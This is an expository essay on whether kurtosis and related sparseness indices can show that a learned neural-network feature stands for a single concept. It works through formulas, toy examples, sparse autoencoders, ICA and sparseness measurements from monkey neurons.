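# Whether kurtosis and other sparseness statistics can show that a learned feature stands for one concept

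## What a monosemantic feature is and what the statistics compute

Kurtosis measures how much of the spread in a set of numbers comes from rare, extreme values. Neuroscientists use it and related sparseness indices to summarise how selectively a brain cell responds to pictures or sounds. Some researchers who study the inside of artificial neural networks go further and treat a high value on these statistics as a sign that part of the network stands for a single concept.

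A simple example shows where that reading could fail. Suppose a language model processes a million tokens (words or word fragments), and one of its features stays at zero on 99% of them and fires at the same strength on the other 10,000. The feature's excess kurtosis is about 95, compared with zero for a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Those 10,000 tokens might all come from DNA sequences, or half might come from DNA sequences and half from legal contracts. The kurtosis is the same in both cases because it depends only on the sizes of the responses, not on the inputs that produced them. A strong, rare response therefore does not by itself show that a feature stands for one concept. It could still be useful evidence if such responses and single concepts usually go together in networks trained in practice.

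### Units, features and concepts

A unit is anything that responds to an input with a single number. For a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex, that number is its firing rate, and for an artificial neuron, it is its activation. A direction can also be a unit. The activations of a layer of artificial neurons form a list of numbers, which is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the distance of that point along any chosen direction is a single number. A feature is a direction, learned by a model or extracted from it afterwards, that may represent some property of the input.

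*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) calls a neuron monosemantic when it corresponds to one natural feature of the input, and polysemantic when it fires for several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are common. In a small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

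Superposition is one proposed explanation for why a single neuron responds to a mixture of features. On this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Each neuron then takes part in many features, and the features' directions overlap. The overlap does little damage as long as the features are rare, because two features that share neurons seldom appear in the same input.

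Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found neurons that mixed features. They explained this with a toy model that has one on/off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and otherwise gives equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always gives equal probability to two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. This matters for sparseness statistics because one active neuron per input is as sparse as a layer's activity can get.

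To pull overlapping features apart, Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. For a list of activations x, the SAE finds

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here each dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on that input (zero or positive), and b is a constant offset. In their main example, Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty drives most strengths to zero on any given input, whether or not the features stand for single concepts, so a sparse response is partly a product of the training method.

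Deciding whether a unit is monosemantic requires choosing how strong a response must be to count and how finely to divide concepts. No formula determines either choice. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) requires a coherent meaning only among inputs whose activation exceeds a chosen level. The division of concepts matters for a neuron that Bricken and colleagues found, which responded to a range of non-English languages. They interpreted it as several features sharing one neuron, but someone who accepts "text that is not in English" as a single concept could call it monosemantic.

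### Four statistics on ten inputs

Write r₁ to rₙ for a unit's responses to n inputs, m for their mean and s² for their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The excess kurtosis that Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) computed in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli* is

excess kurtosis = (1/n) Σ(rᵢ − m)⁴ / s⁴ − 3

Kurtosis gives extreme values more weight because it raises each deviation from the mean to the fourth power, so a response three times as far from the mean as another adds 81 times as much to the sum. Dividing by s⁴ removes the scale of measurement, and subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a Gaussian zero. Some authors don't subtract the 3, so a reported kurtosis of 3 can mean that the distribution is no heavier-tailed than a Gaussian.

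The Treves–Rolls index, which Rolls and Tovee (1995) applied to face-responsive neurons in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, compares the square of the average response with the average of the squares:

a = (Σrᵢ / n)² / (Σrᵢ² / n)

For a unit that is either fully on or fully off, a equals the share of inputs that turn it on, so a value of 0.2 means 20% of inputs. Low values mean sparse responding, which many people find back to front. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, reversed the scale and stretched it to run from 0 to 1:

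S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

The response fraction is the share of the n inputs that drive the unit above a threshold θ, which the analyst chooses.

Suppose a unit gives one response of 10 and nine responses of zero. The mean is 1 and the mean of the squares is 10, so a = 1²/10 = 0.1 and S = 0.9/0.9 = 1, the maximum. The variance is 10 − 1 = 9. One response lies 9 above the mean and nine lie 1 below it, so the fourth powers of the deviations average (6,561 + 9)/10 = 657. Dividing by the square of the variance, 81, gives 8.11, and subtracting 3 leaves an excess kurtosis of about 5.1. The response fraction is 0.1 for any threshold from zero up to, but not including, 10.

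A unit that responds equally to everything has a = 1 and S = 0. Its kurtosis is undefined because its variance is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. The table compares these two units with three others, using a threshold of 4 for the response fraction.

| Responses to ten inputs | a | S | Excess kurtosis | Response fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 10, nine zeros | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
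| Two 10s, eight zeros | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 10, 5, 3, 1, 1, five zeros | 0.29 | 0.78 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| One 20, nine 10s | 0.93 | 0.08 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Ten 10s | 1.00 | 0.00 | undefined | 1.0 |

The four statistics can rank units differently by sparseness. Both a and S rank the unit with two responses of 10 as sparser than the graded unit below it. Kurtosis reverses that order because the graded unit has a single value far from the rest. The fourth row adds 10 to every response in the first row, which leaves kurtosis unchanged but lowers S from 1 to 0.08. This happens because kurtosis depends only on the shape of the distribution, whereas a and S also depend on where zero lies, which makes them sensitive to a neuron's resting activity.

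The measure a is also misleading when responses can be negative, as they can for a direction in activation space. A unit that gives +1 to half its inputs and −1 to the other half has a mean of zero, so a = 0. This value indicates extreme sparseness, even though the unit responds to every input. Rolls and Tovee designed their calculation for firing rates, which are never negative.

Rolls and Treves (2011) give reference values for interpreting measurements of a. A unit that responds to just one of n inputs has a = 1/n. If firing rates follow an exponential distribution, with many low rates and progressively fewer high ones, a is 0.5. If all rates up to a maximum are equally common, a is 0.75. Excess kurtosis is 6 for the exponential distribution and −1.2 for the uniform one. Unlike S, which has a maximum of 1, kurtosis has no fixed maximum. A unit that responds to just one of ten inputs has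 an excess kurtosis of 5.1, and a unit that responds to just one of a thousand has an excess kurtosis of about 995.

### One formula, several distributions

The same formula can be applied to different sets of numbers. Lehky and colleagues recorded 674 neurons in monkeys that viewed 806 photographs, which gives a table with a column for each neuron and a row for each picture. Kurtosis down a column describes how unevenly one neuron responds across the pictures. This is usually called lifetime sparseness, though Lehky and colleagues call it single-neuron selectivity. Kurtosis along a row describes how unevenly the neurons respond to one picture, which is called population sparseness. The indices a and S can also be computed in either direction.

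Population sparseness can be high even when lifetime sparseness is zero. In an example from Lehky and colleagues, 99 neurons fire at 10 spikes per second to every picture and one neuron fires at 100 to every picture. Each row of the table holds all the neurons' responses to one picture, and it has one extreme value and an excess kurtosis of about 95. Each column holds one neuron's responses to all the pictures. These are all the same, so the lifetime S is zero and no neuron distinguishes one picture from another. Only lifetime sparseness measures how selectively a single unit responds to different inputs, so only it could bear on whether a unit stands for one concept. Researchers sometimes mix the two kinds of sparseness by pooling the whole table, as Vinje and Gallant did when they took the kurtosis of all responses from all cells to all stimuli.

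Interpretability researchers also take kurtosis over other sets of numbers. *CRANE* (2026) describes a method for finding neurons tied to a particular language, using a statistic close to the lifetime version. The method gives each neuron a relevance value on each input, takes the kurtosis of those values separately for each language, and selects neurons whose score, relative to others in their layer, exceeds a threshold.

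Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, compute kurtosis from a neuron's weights without running any inputs through the model. They take the neuron's weight vector w, the fixed list of numbers that sets what the neuron reads from or writes to the rest of the network, and multiply it by the matrix U that the model uses to turn its internal state into scores for the next token. The product z = wU has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. For an output weight vector, large positive entries mark the tokens the neuron promotes, and large negative entries mark those it suppresses. High kurtosis over these entries means that the neuron acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the rest. The paper proposes this "vocabulary kurtosis" as a proxy for monosemantic directions.

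Vocabulary kurtosis and lifetime kurtosis can differ for the same neuron. A neuron might fire on a wide range of text and promote only a handful of tokens, or fire on one rare topic and slightly affect thousands of tokens. Evidence that one of these statistics tracks single concepts therefore does not show that the other does.

### What a valid measure would have to do

A valid measure of monosemanticity would give repeatable values and agree with independent evidence that a unit responds to one concept. It would not change for unrelated reasons, such as how common the concept is.

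Kurtosis can vary widely between small samples because it depends so heavily on a few extreme values. For the earlier feature that fires on 1% of tokens, a random sample of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of containing no firings, which leaves both kurtosis and S undefined. Excess kurtosis is 95 if the sample contains one firing, 45 if it contains two and 28 if it contains three, while S falls only from 1 to 0.98. A sample of a million tokens removes most of this noise, but the results still depend on the choice of text. Rolls and Treves warn that sparseness measures depend strongly on the set of stimuli, and the statistics for a Korean-text feature will differ greatly between a Korean newspaper archive and a collection of English novels.

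Independent evidence has to come from what the inputs contain. Bricken and colleagues give a good example of collecting it, for an SAE feature that appeared to detect Arabic script. They scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in the data overall, then compared the feature's activations with those scores. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5. These shares measure specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the feature fires. The feature had lower sensitivity, because it missed some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-", on which a different feature fired. Specificity matters more than sensitivity for ruling out polysemanticity.

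Few concepts can be identified by their alphabet, so researchers usually need a reader to judge the examples. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the language model Claude 3 Opus rated roughly 1,000 activating examples for each of several features. Specificity was again high for strong activations and lower for weak ones. Both studies chose features that were easy to interpret, so their results show how to gather the evidence but provide little information about the typical feature.

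Toy models allow a stricter check because the experimenter builds the features into the data. Jermyn and colleagues divided each neuron's response to its most effective feature by the sum of its responses to all features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to two scores 0.5. This score resembles a sparseness index, but it measures responses across known features, whereas kurtosis measures them across unlabelled inputs.

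The most common source of independent evidence is the automated interpretability score. One language model writes a description of a unit from examples that activate it strongly, and a second model uses the description to predict the unit's activations on new text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out a flaw in versions of the score that sort activations into equal-width bins up to the unit's maximum. One outlier widens the bins, so inputs with meaningfully different activations get the same label. Outliers also raise kurtosis, so a correlation between kurtosis and such a score could arise partly from outliers rather than from units standing for single concepts.

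Other measures of monosemanticity have a similar problem. One score uses a separate encoder, a model that maps each input to a point in space, and rates a unit by how similar the points are for the inputs that activate it. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that this score can be too high when the encoder's points are unevenly spread across directions, regardless of how coherent the unit is.

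Frequency is the most obvious influence on kurtosis that is unrelated to whether a feature stands for one concept. An on/off unit that fires on a share p of inputs has an excess kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. A perfect detector of Arabic script, which appears in 0.13% of tokens, would therefore score about 764. If the detected concept were present in a quarter of all tokens, a perfect detector would score about −0.7, below the Gaussian's 0.

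## What the formulas can and cannot distinguish

Kurtosis falls when a unit mixes many features, and this is the main reason to treat a high value as a sign of monosemanticity. According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities has a roughly Gaussian distribution under fairly general conditions. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, point out that even a sum of two independent quantities is usually closer to Gaussian than either one alone. A unit that adds up many features should therefore have a roughly Gaussian response distribution, while a unit that carries one rare feature should have heavy tails.

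### How mixing lowers kurtosis

The size of the effect follows from two rules that Hyvärinen and Oja give for unnormalized kurtosis, which for a response y with a mean of zero is the average of y⁴ minus three times the square of the average of y². Dividing it by the squared variance gives excess kurtosis. The unnormalized kurtosis of a sum of independent responses is the sum of their unnormalized kurtoses, and multiplying a response by a constant α multiplies its unnormalized kurtosis by α⁴.

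Suppose a unit adds up n independent features, each with variance v and undivided kurtosis k. The sum has variance nv and undivided kurtosis nk, so

excess kurtosis of the sum = nk / (nv)² = (1/n) × (k / v²)

A single feature has excess kurtosis k/v², and mixing n equally strong features divides this value by n. For on/off features present in 1% of inputs, excess kurtosis is 95 for a single feature, 9.5 for a unit that mixes ten, and 0.95 for a unit that mixes a hundred.

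Real mixtures seldom weight their features equally. If feature i enters with weight wᵢ, the mixture's excess kurtosis is the single-feature value times Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)² instead of 1/n. For example, if a unit gives weight 1 to one feature and 0.1 to each of a hundred others, the hundred weak features supply half the variance and lower the excess kurtosis from 95 to 24.

Superposition produces mixtures of this kind, because a direction that matches one feature also picks up a little of the many features that overlap it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that this interference should be roughly Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, and that directions matching a feature should therefore stand out by their heavy tails.

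A hypothetical layer has 512 dimensions and 4,096 independent on/off features, all equally strong, each present in 1% of inputs and each pointing in a random direction. A randomly chosen direction in this layer has an excess kurtosis of about 0.07, while a direction that exactly matches one of the features has about 1.2. The feature itself has an excess kurtosis of 95, but the value along its direction is much lower because interference from the other features has eight times the feature's variance. An SAE can remove much of this interference by setting weak responses to zero, so the same feature could score much higher when an SAE extracts it than when a researcher measures along its direction.

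### Why projection pursuit and ICA use kurtosis

Statisticians looked for non-Gaussian directions long before anyone applied the idea to language models. A projection of a data set is the list of positions of its points along one chosen direction. Projection pursuit searches for directions whose projections have visible structure, such as clusters. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* cites their theorem as one justification for looking mainly at projections that are far from Gaussian. When almost every projection is close to Gaussian, an analyst learns little about the data from finding one that is, and cannot conclude from it that the data lack structure. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011),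 in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, warn against concluding that a whole data set is Gaussian because several of its projections look Gaussian.

Independent component analysis (ICA) adds a model of where the data come from. It treats each measurement as a mixture of independent, non-Gaussian sources, as when two microphones each record two people talking at once. The task is to recover the separate voices. Hyvärinen and Oja show why a search for extreme kurtosis can do this. Scale two sources to a variance of 1 and mix them with weights z₁ and z₂, where z₁² + z₂² = 1, so that the mixture also has a variance of 1. Its excess kurtosis is

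z₁⁴k₁ + z₂⁴k₂

where k₁ and k₂ are the excess kurtoses of the sources. If both are 95, an equal mixture has 47.5, and a mixture that takes 80% of its variance from one source has about 65. Only a pure source reaches 95. An algorithm that keeps turning towards higher kurtosis therefore ends at a source.

Liu and Han (2026) apply this reasoning to language models in *ICA Lens*. They start from the intuition that many interpretable directions respond selectively to tokens, and that selective directions should look less Gaussian than random ones.

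The guarantee depends on the assumptions of the ICA model, though, which in its basic version are that the sources are independent and that there are as many measurements as sources. A network in superposition has more features than neurons, and concepts are often not independent (a token inside a Korean sentence is unlikely to be inside an HTTP request too). Hyvärinen and Oja note that when the ICA model fails, the search still returns projection-pursuit directions, which are directions with unusual projections. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that these directions are sources, let alone concepts.

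### Reassigning responses among inputs

According to the mixing argument, a unit that adds up many independent features of a given rarity will have low kurtosis. A researcher who computes kurtosis needs to reason in the other direction, from a high value to a single concept, and there is a basic obstacle to this inference.

Kurtosis, a, S and the response fraction are all computed from sums or counts over a list of responses, so they do not depend on which inputs produced which responses. The example of DNA sequences and legal contracts showed this for kurtosis.

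Suppose two of ten photographs show the same lighthouse, and a unit gives a response of 10 to two of the ten and zero to the rest. There are 45 pairs of photographs it could respond to. With one pair, the unit is a perfect lighthouse detector, and with the other 44 it responds to at most one picture of the lighthouse. All 45 possible units have the same excess kurtosis (0.25), S (0.89) and response fraction (0.2). If a unit fires on 10,000 of a million tokens, there are vastly more possible sets of tokens, and in nearly all of them the tokens have nothing in common.

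The response distribution does not record which input gave which value, so no summary of it, including kurtosis, skewness and entropy, can show whether the inputs a feature responds to share a concept. Vocabulary kurtosis has the same limitation because it does not depend on which token gets which value. A neuron that promotes the names of the twelve months and a neuron that promotes twelve unrelated words can have identical vocabulary kurtosis. Telling them apart requires information about what the tokens mean.

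Kurtosis is also unchanged when every response changes sign. A unit that is on for 99% of inputs has the same excess kurtosis, 95, as a unit that is on for 1%. But a is 0.99 for the first unit and 0.01 for the second, so S differs too.

Kurtosis and monosemanticity could still be linked in practice. Training does not assign responses at random, and it might seldom produce a unit that fires strongly on a few unrelated kinds of input. But that would be a fact about trained networks, and only experiments that look at the inputs could establish it. Liu and Han, who favour non-Gaussian directions, accept that non-Gaussianity marks a direction as statistically unusual but does not show what in the text makes it so.

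### The frequency of the concept

The earlier formula for the excess kurtosis of an on/off unit, 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, depends only on p, the share of inputs that turn the unit on. To derive it, let the unit's response be 1 when on and 0 when off. The mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p). A response of 1 lies 1 − p above the mean and a response of 0 lies p below it, so the average fourth power of the deviations is

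p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)p⁴ = p(1 − p)[1 − 3p(1 − p)]

Dividing by the squared variance, p²(1 − p)², and subtracting 3 gives the formula as a single fraction:

excess kurtosis = [1 − 6p(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)]

This formula does not include the number of concepts a unit fires for. A unit that fires for two concepts, each present in 1% of inputs and never both at once, is on for 2% of inputs and has an excess kurtosis of 45, the same as a perfect detector of one concept present in 2% of inputs. A unit that fires for ten unrelated concepts, each present in 0.1% of inputs and never together, has an excess kurtosis of 95, the same as a perfect detector of one concept present in 1% of inputs.

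| Share of inputs that turn the unit on | Excess kurtosis | S (large sample) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,995 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1% | 995 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 95 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 45 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 15 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 0.90 |
| 21% | about 0 | 0.79 |
| 50% | −2 | 0.50 |

Like kurtosis, S depends only on how often the unit is on, though the weakness is milder. S is about 1 − p, so it barely changes among rare concepts, while kurtosis varies a hundredfold among them.

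The formula gives zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6, which happens at p ≈ 0.21 and p ≈ 0.79. A perfect detector of a concept present in 21% of inputs therefore has the same excess kurtosis as a Gaussian. Between 21% and 79%, a perfect detector scores below zero, with a minimum of −2 at 50%. Hyvärinen and Oja mention that some non-Gaussian variables have zero kurtosis and describe them as very rare. The 21% detector is one of them. ICA has less trouble with more common concepts, because it usually takes the absolute value of kurtosis, so a score of −2 also counts as non-Gaussian. A search for high kurtosis alone would miss both the 21% detector and those with negative scores.

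Features that fire often can be as monosemantic as rare ones. In a small language model, Cunningham and colleagues found SAE features that fire only on the word "the", only on full stops or only on newline characters. If "the" made up 5% of tokens, a perfect on/off detector for it would have an excess kurtosis of about 15. The Arabic-script detector scores 764 because it fires less often, but it is no more monosemantic.

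When the frequency of the features is fixed, mixing them in one neuron still lowers its score. In Bricken and colleagues' toy model, which has four equally common and mutually exclusive features, a neuron that fires for one feature is on for 25% of inputs and has an excess kurtosis of −0.67, while a neuron that fires for two is on for 50% and has −2. If the same four features each appeared in 1% of inputs, the two neurons would score 95 and 45. The single-feature neuron scores higher in both versions, but a researcher cannot interpret a score of 45 without knowing how common the features are, and a researcher who knew that would already know what the neuron responds to.

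Comparing only units that fire equally often does not solve the problem. On/off units with the same p all have the same kurtosis. Among units with graded responses, the remaining differences in kurtosis come from how unequal the firing strengths are. Suppose a unit fires on 1% of inputs and its firing strengths follow an exponential distribution, with many weak firings and a few strong ones. Its excess kurtosis is about 597, compared with 95 for an on/off unit that fires equally often. Despite this difference, the inputs that make either unit fire could all share one concept or involve several.

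### Peak, tails and the largest responses

Statisticians have disputed for decades the long-standing textbook description of kurtosis as a measure of how peaked a distribution is. Under that description, a high value for an SAE feature would reflect the tall spike at zero, which comes from inputs that don't activate the feature. The dispute matters here because it affects which inputs we take a feature's kurtosis to depend on.

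Vidmar and Vratanar (2025), in *Severe problems with kurtosis*, trace part of the confusion to a joke. In 1927 the statistician William Gosset ("Student") correctly described high-kurtosis curves as having longer tails than the normal curve, then illustrated low and high kurtosis with drawings of a platypus and two kangaroos. Vidmar and Vratanar suspect that the drawings gave readers the wrong idea about the tails. Critics began to challenge in print the view that kurtosis measures peakedness around 1970. Lawrence DeCarlo's *On the Meaning and Use of Kurtosis* (1997) took a middle position, linking high kurtosis to both heavy tails and a sharper peak when a distribution is symmetric and has a single hump. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argued that one can infer virtually nothing about the peak's shape from kurtosis, and that its only unambiguous interpretation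 concerns the tails. Vidmar and Vratanar regard the matter as settled in Westfall's favour.

The arithmetic supports Westfall. Before 3 is subtracted, kurtosis is the average of z⁴, where z is a response's distance from the mean in standard deviations. Responses within one standard deviation of the mean have z⁴ no greater than 1, so together they can add at most 1 to the average. For an on/off unit that fires on 1% of inputs, the average is 98. The silent 99% of inputs contribute about 0.0001 to that average, and the firings contribute the rest. The silent inputs affect kurtosis only indirectly, by keeping the standard deviation so small that each firing is about ten standard deviations from the mean.

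A spike at zero can also occur without high kurtosis. A unit that is exactly zero on 60% of inputs and fully on for the other 40% has the sharpest possible spike, but its excess kurtosis is −1.8.

Because kurtosis depends heavily on the tails, it can miss polysemanticity when a unit responds strongly to one concept and weakly to another. Suppose a unit fires at full strength for a concept present in 1% of inputs and at 30% of full strength for an unrelated concept that is equally common and never appears with the first. Half of the unit's firings then have nothing to do with its main concept, but the excess kurtosis falls only from 95 to 80, about the same as for a perfect detector of one concept present in 1.2% of inputs.

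Cunningham and colleagues found roughly this pattern in one dimension of a model's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Apostrophes accounted for a large fraction of the tokens at the dimension's highest activations but explained very little of the variation at middle and low ones. The researchers classed the dimension as polysemantic because it represented different information at different levels of activation. A statistic that depends mainly on the highest activations would be poor at finding such cases.

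A single input can dominate kurtosis. If the feature that fires at the same strength on 10,000 of a million tokens instead fired ten times as strongly on one of those 10,000, its excess kurtosis would roughly double, from 95 to about 193, while S would stay at 0.99. Hyvärinen and Oja warn that in ICA, kurtosis may depend on a few observations in the tails, which may be mistaken or irrelevant.

For the same reason, kurtosis estimates can be noisy even in fairly large samples. Vidmar and Vratanar drew 100,000 samples from each of several known distributions and calculated the skewness and kurtosis of each sample. For the lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail, the vast majority of the results were very far from the true values, even with 1,000 numbers per sample. In a separate set of 1,000 samples of 100 numbers, none of the 95% confidence intervals for the lognormal's kurtosis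 contained the true value. The response distribution of a sparse feature also has a long right tail, so a kurtosis computed from a few hundred or a few thousand inputs is not very reliable.

Hyvärinen and Oja recommend less fragile measures of non-Gaussianity, such as negentropy, which compares the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of a distribution with that of a Gaussian of the same variance. Negentropy is zero only for a Gaussian, so it would distinguish the 21% detector's response distribution from a bell curve. Exact negentropy is difficult to compute, so they use approximations built from functions that grow more slowly than the fourth power and therefore give outliers less weight. These measures address outliers and misleading zeros, but they still depend only on the response distribution, so reassigning the responses among inputs doesn't change them either.

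### Heavy tails from variation in scale

Projections onto a direction can have heavy tails even when the direction has no connection with any concept. It is enough for some inputs to produce activation vectors with a larger norm, or length, than others. A vector with ten times the usual norm tends to have projections ten times as large in every direction.

Consider a direction along which the projections are purely Gaussian for inputs of any given norm. Let σ be the standard deviation of the projection, which is proportional to the norm. For a fixed σ, the average square is σ² and the average fourth power is 3σ⁴. When σ varies between inputs, the excess kurtosis of the whole collection is

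3 × (average of σ⁴) / (average of σ²)² − 3

If σ is 1 for 99% of inputs and 10 for the remaining 1%, the average of σ² is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99 and the average of σ⁴ is 0.99 + 100 = 100.99. The excess kurtosis is then 3 × 100.99 / 1.99² − 3, or about 73.5, which is not far below the 95 of a perfect detector for a concept present in 1% of inputs. Even if the variation is much milder, with half the inputs having twice the norm of the other half, the excess kurtosis is about 1.1. That exceeds the 0.95 of a unit that mixes a hundred independent features, each present in 1% of inputs.

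Building on Diaconis and Freedman, Dümbgen and Zerial prove that most projections of high-dimensional data look like a mixture of Gaussians with different widths. This holds when two inputs drawn independently are nearly at right angles and the squared norm, divided by the number of dimensions, approaches a fixed distribution as the number of dimensions grows. The distribution of squared norms determines the proportions of the mixture, so the projections look like a single Gaussian only if the norm is nearly constant. In a layer where the norm varies widely, projections onto almost any direction will therefore have heavy tails, and an excess kurtosis of 70 might not distinguish a learned feature from a random direction.

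Researchers can partly correct for this problem. Liu and Han divide each activation vector by its norm before fitting ICA, because a few token positions have extremely large norms. Another option is to compare a feature's kurtosis with that of random directions in the same layer, which are affected by the same variation in norm. Either step makes a high score better evidence that a direction is special, but not that the inputs at its extremes share a concept.

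Sparse features can themselves make the norm vary. Dümbgen and Zerial give an example with a very large number of dimensions, each independently on or off, and an average of λ on at a time. Some inputs turn on more dimensions than others, so their norms differ, and a random direction has an excess kurtosis of 3/λ, which is 3 when λ = 1. A random direction here mixes thousands of features but is still noticeably heavy-tailed, because few of them are active at once.

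### Which kinds of mixing would lower the score

That example points to a limit on the central-limit argument. Mixing brings a unit close to a Gaussian only if several of the mixed features tend to be present in the same input. For n independent on/off features, each present in a small share p of inputs, dividing the single-feature value by n gives approximately

excess kurtosis ≈ 1 / (np)

The product np is the average number of the unit's features that are present in an input. If a unit adds up 100 features that are each present in 1% of inputs, np is 1 and the unit's excess kurtosis is 0.95. If each feature is present in only 0.01% of inputs, np is 0.01 and the excess kurtosis is about 100. This is slightly higher than the excess kurtosis of a perfect detector of one concept present in 1% of inputs, even though the unit responds to 100 unrelated concepts.

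Kurtosis could detect dense mixing, in which a typical input contains several of the features that drive a unit. For example, a random direction in a layer with many active features should have low kurtosis if the norm of the layer's activations doesn't vary much between inputs. Even then, a low score is ambiguous, because a perfect detector of a common concept also has low kurtosis.

Kurtosis cannot distinguish a unit that responds to one concept from a unit that responds to several rarer ones. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If each of these made up 0.5% of the tokens and they never overlapped, an on/off unit for all four would score 45, the same as an on/off unit for a single concept that made up 2% of the tokens. Superposition works best for features that seldom appear together, so researchers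 have reason to expect this kind of polysemanticity.

The sparsity penalty in SAE training already removes much of the dense mixing, so a polysemantic feature that remains after training is more likely to fire rarely but in response to two or three unrelated concepts. Kurtosis might therefore help distinguish SAE features as a group from random directions but be of little use for deciding which SAE features are monosemantic.

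## Single-neuron and population sparseness in animal recordings

Neuroscientists first used sparseness indices to study how few neurons must fire to encode an image and how many memories a network can hold. Some also drew conclusions about what the neurons represent, but they relied mostly on other evidence.

### Efficient codes and memory capacity

A sparse code describes each input with a few strongly active neurons out of many. The idea grew out of a suggestion by Horace Barlow, recounted in *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, that neurons in the visual cortex might respond to certain patterns because those patterns describe natural images efficiently. David Field argued for sparse codes in the 1990s, and he and Bruno Olshausen built a model that learns one from photographs.

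*Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* describes the Olshausen–Field model, which rebuilds an image as a sum of fixed patterns, each with its own strength, much as an SAE rebuilds a language model's activations. The model is trained to find patterns that rebuild images accurately with sparse strengths, meaning strengths that are very small or very large in absolute value more often than a Gaussian variable would be. Trained on natural images, it learned patterns resembling the receptive fields of simple cells in V1, the primary visual cortex. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene, and the arrangement of light and dark within it, that drives the neuron. For a simple cell, this is typically an edge or bar at a particular place and angle.

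Searching directly for filters with the highest response kurtosis gives similar patterns. However, Dario Ringach found important differences between the receptive fields of macaque simple cells and the patterns that ICA learns. High kurtosis was a goal of training in all this work. Researchers looked at the pattern a model unit had learned and compared it with animal recordings to conclude that the unit responded to edges.

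Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls came to sparseness from the study of memory. In 1991 they analysed networks that store patterns of firing and can retrieve a whole pattern from part of it, as the hippocampus may do. Rolls and Tovee give the result: the largest number of patterns that such a network can retrieve is approximately

p = kC / (a ln(1/a))

where C is the number of modifiable connections each neuron receives, a is the Treves–Rolls index of the stored patterns, and k is a factor of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 that depends on the details of the network. With 10,000 connections per neuron and k = 0.25, a network could hold about 32,000 patterns if a is 0.02, but only about 7,800 if a is 0.2. The formula is purely about capacity. It gives the same answer whether the stored patterns stand for faces, places or nothing at all.

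### Face-responsive neurons

Rolls and Tovee measured the index in 14 neurons from the temporal cortex of two macaques. They had chosen neurons that responded more than twice as strongly to the best face as to the best non-face picture. The monkeys saw 23 pictures of human and monkey faces and 45 other images, mostly natural scenes such as woodland.

Resting, or spontaneous, firing raises the sparseness index a, so Rolls and Tovee calculated it twice, once from the full firing rate and once from the increase over the spontaneous rate, counting any decrease as zero. They considered the full-rate version more important because the next neuron in a network receives the full rate.

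| Pictures | Mean a, full firing rate | Mean a, spontaneous rate subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| All 68 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 23 faces | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 45 others | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Rolls and Tovee concluded that these neurons use a distributed code, in which each neuron responds to many faces and each face activates many neurons. This counted against "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to one particular person or object. The index is well suited to this negative conclusion because a neuron that responded to just one of the 68 pictures would have an a of about 0.015, far below any value in the table. But a high a cannot show that a neuron doesn't stand for a single concept, because "face" is itself a concept and covers 23 of the pictures.

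Rolls and Tovee used two other analyses to find out what the neurons represented. First, they calculated how much information a neuron's firing rate gave about which picture the monkey was seeing. The average was 0.39 bits for 20 faces and 0.07 bits for 20 non-face pictures (identifying one of 20 equally likely pictures with certainty takes 4.3 bits). Second, they drew a map that placed pictures close together if the neurons responded to them similarly. The faces were spread across the map, and most of the non-face pictures were bunched together. They concluded that the neurons carried information about which face was present, but little about which non-face picture was.

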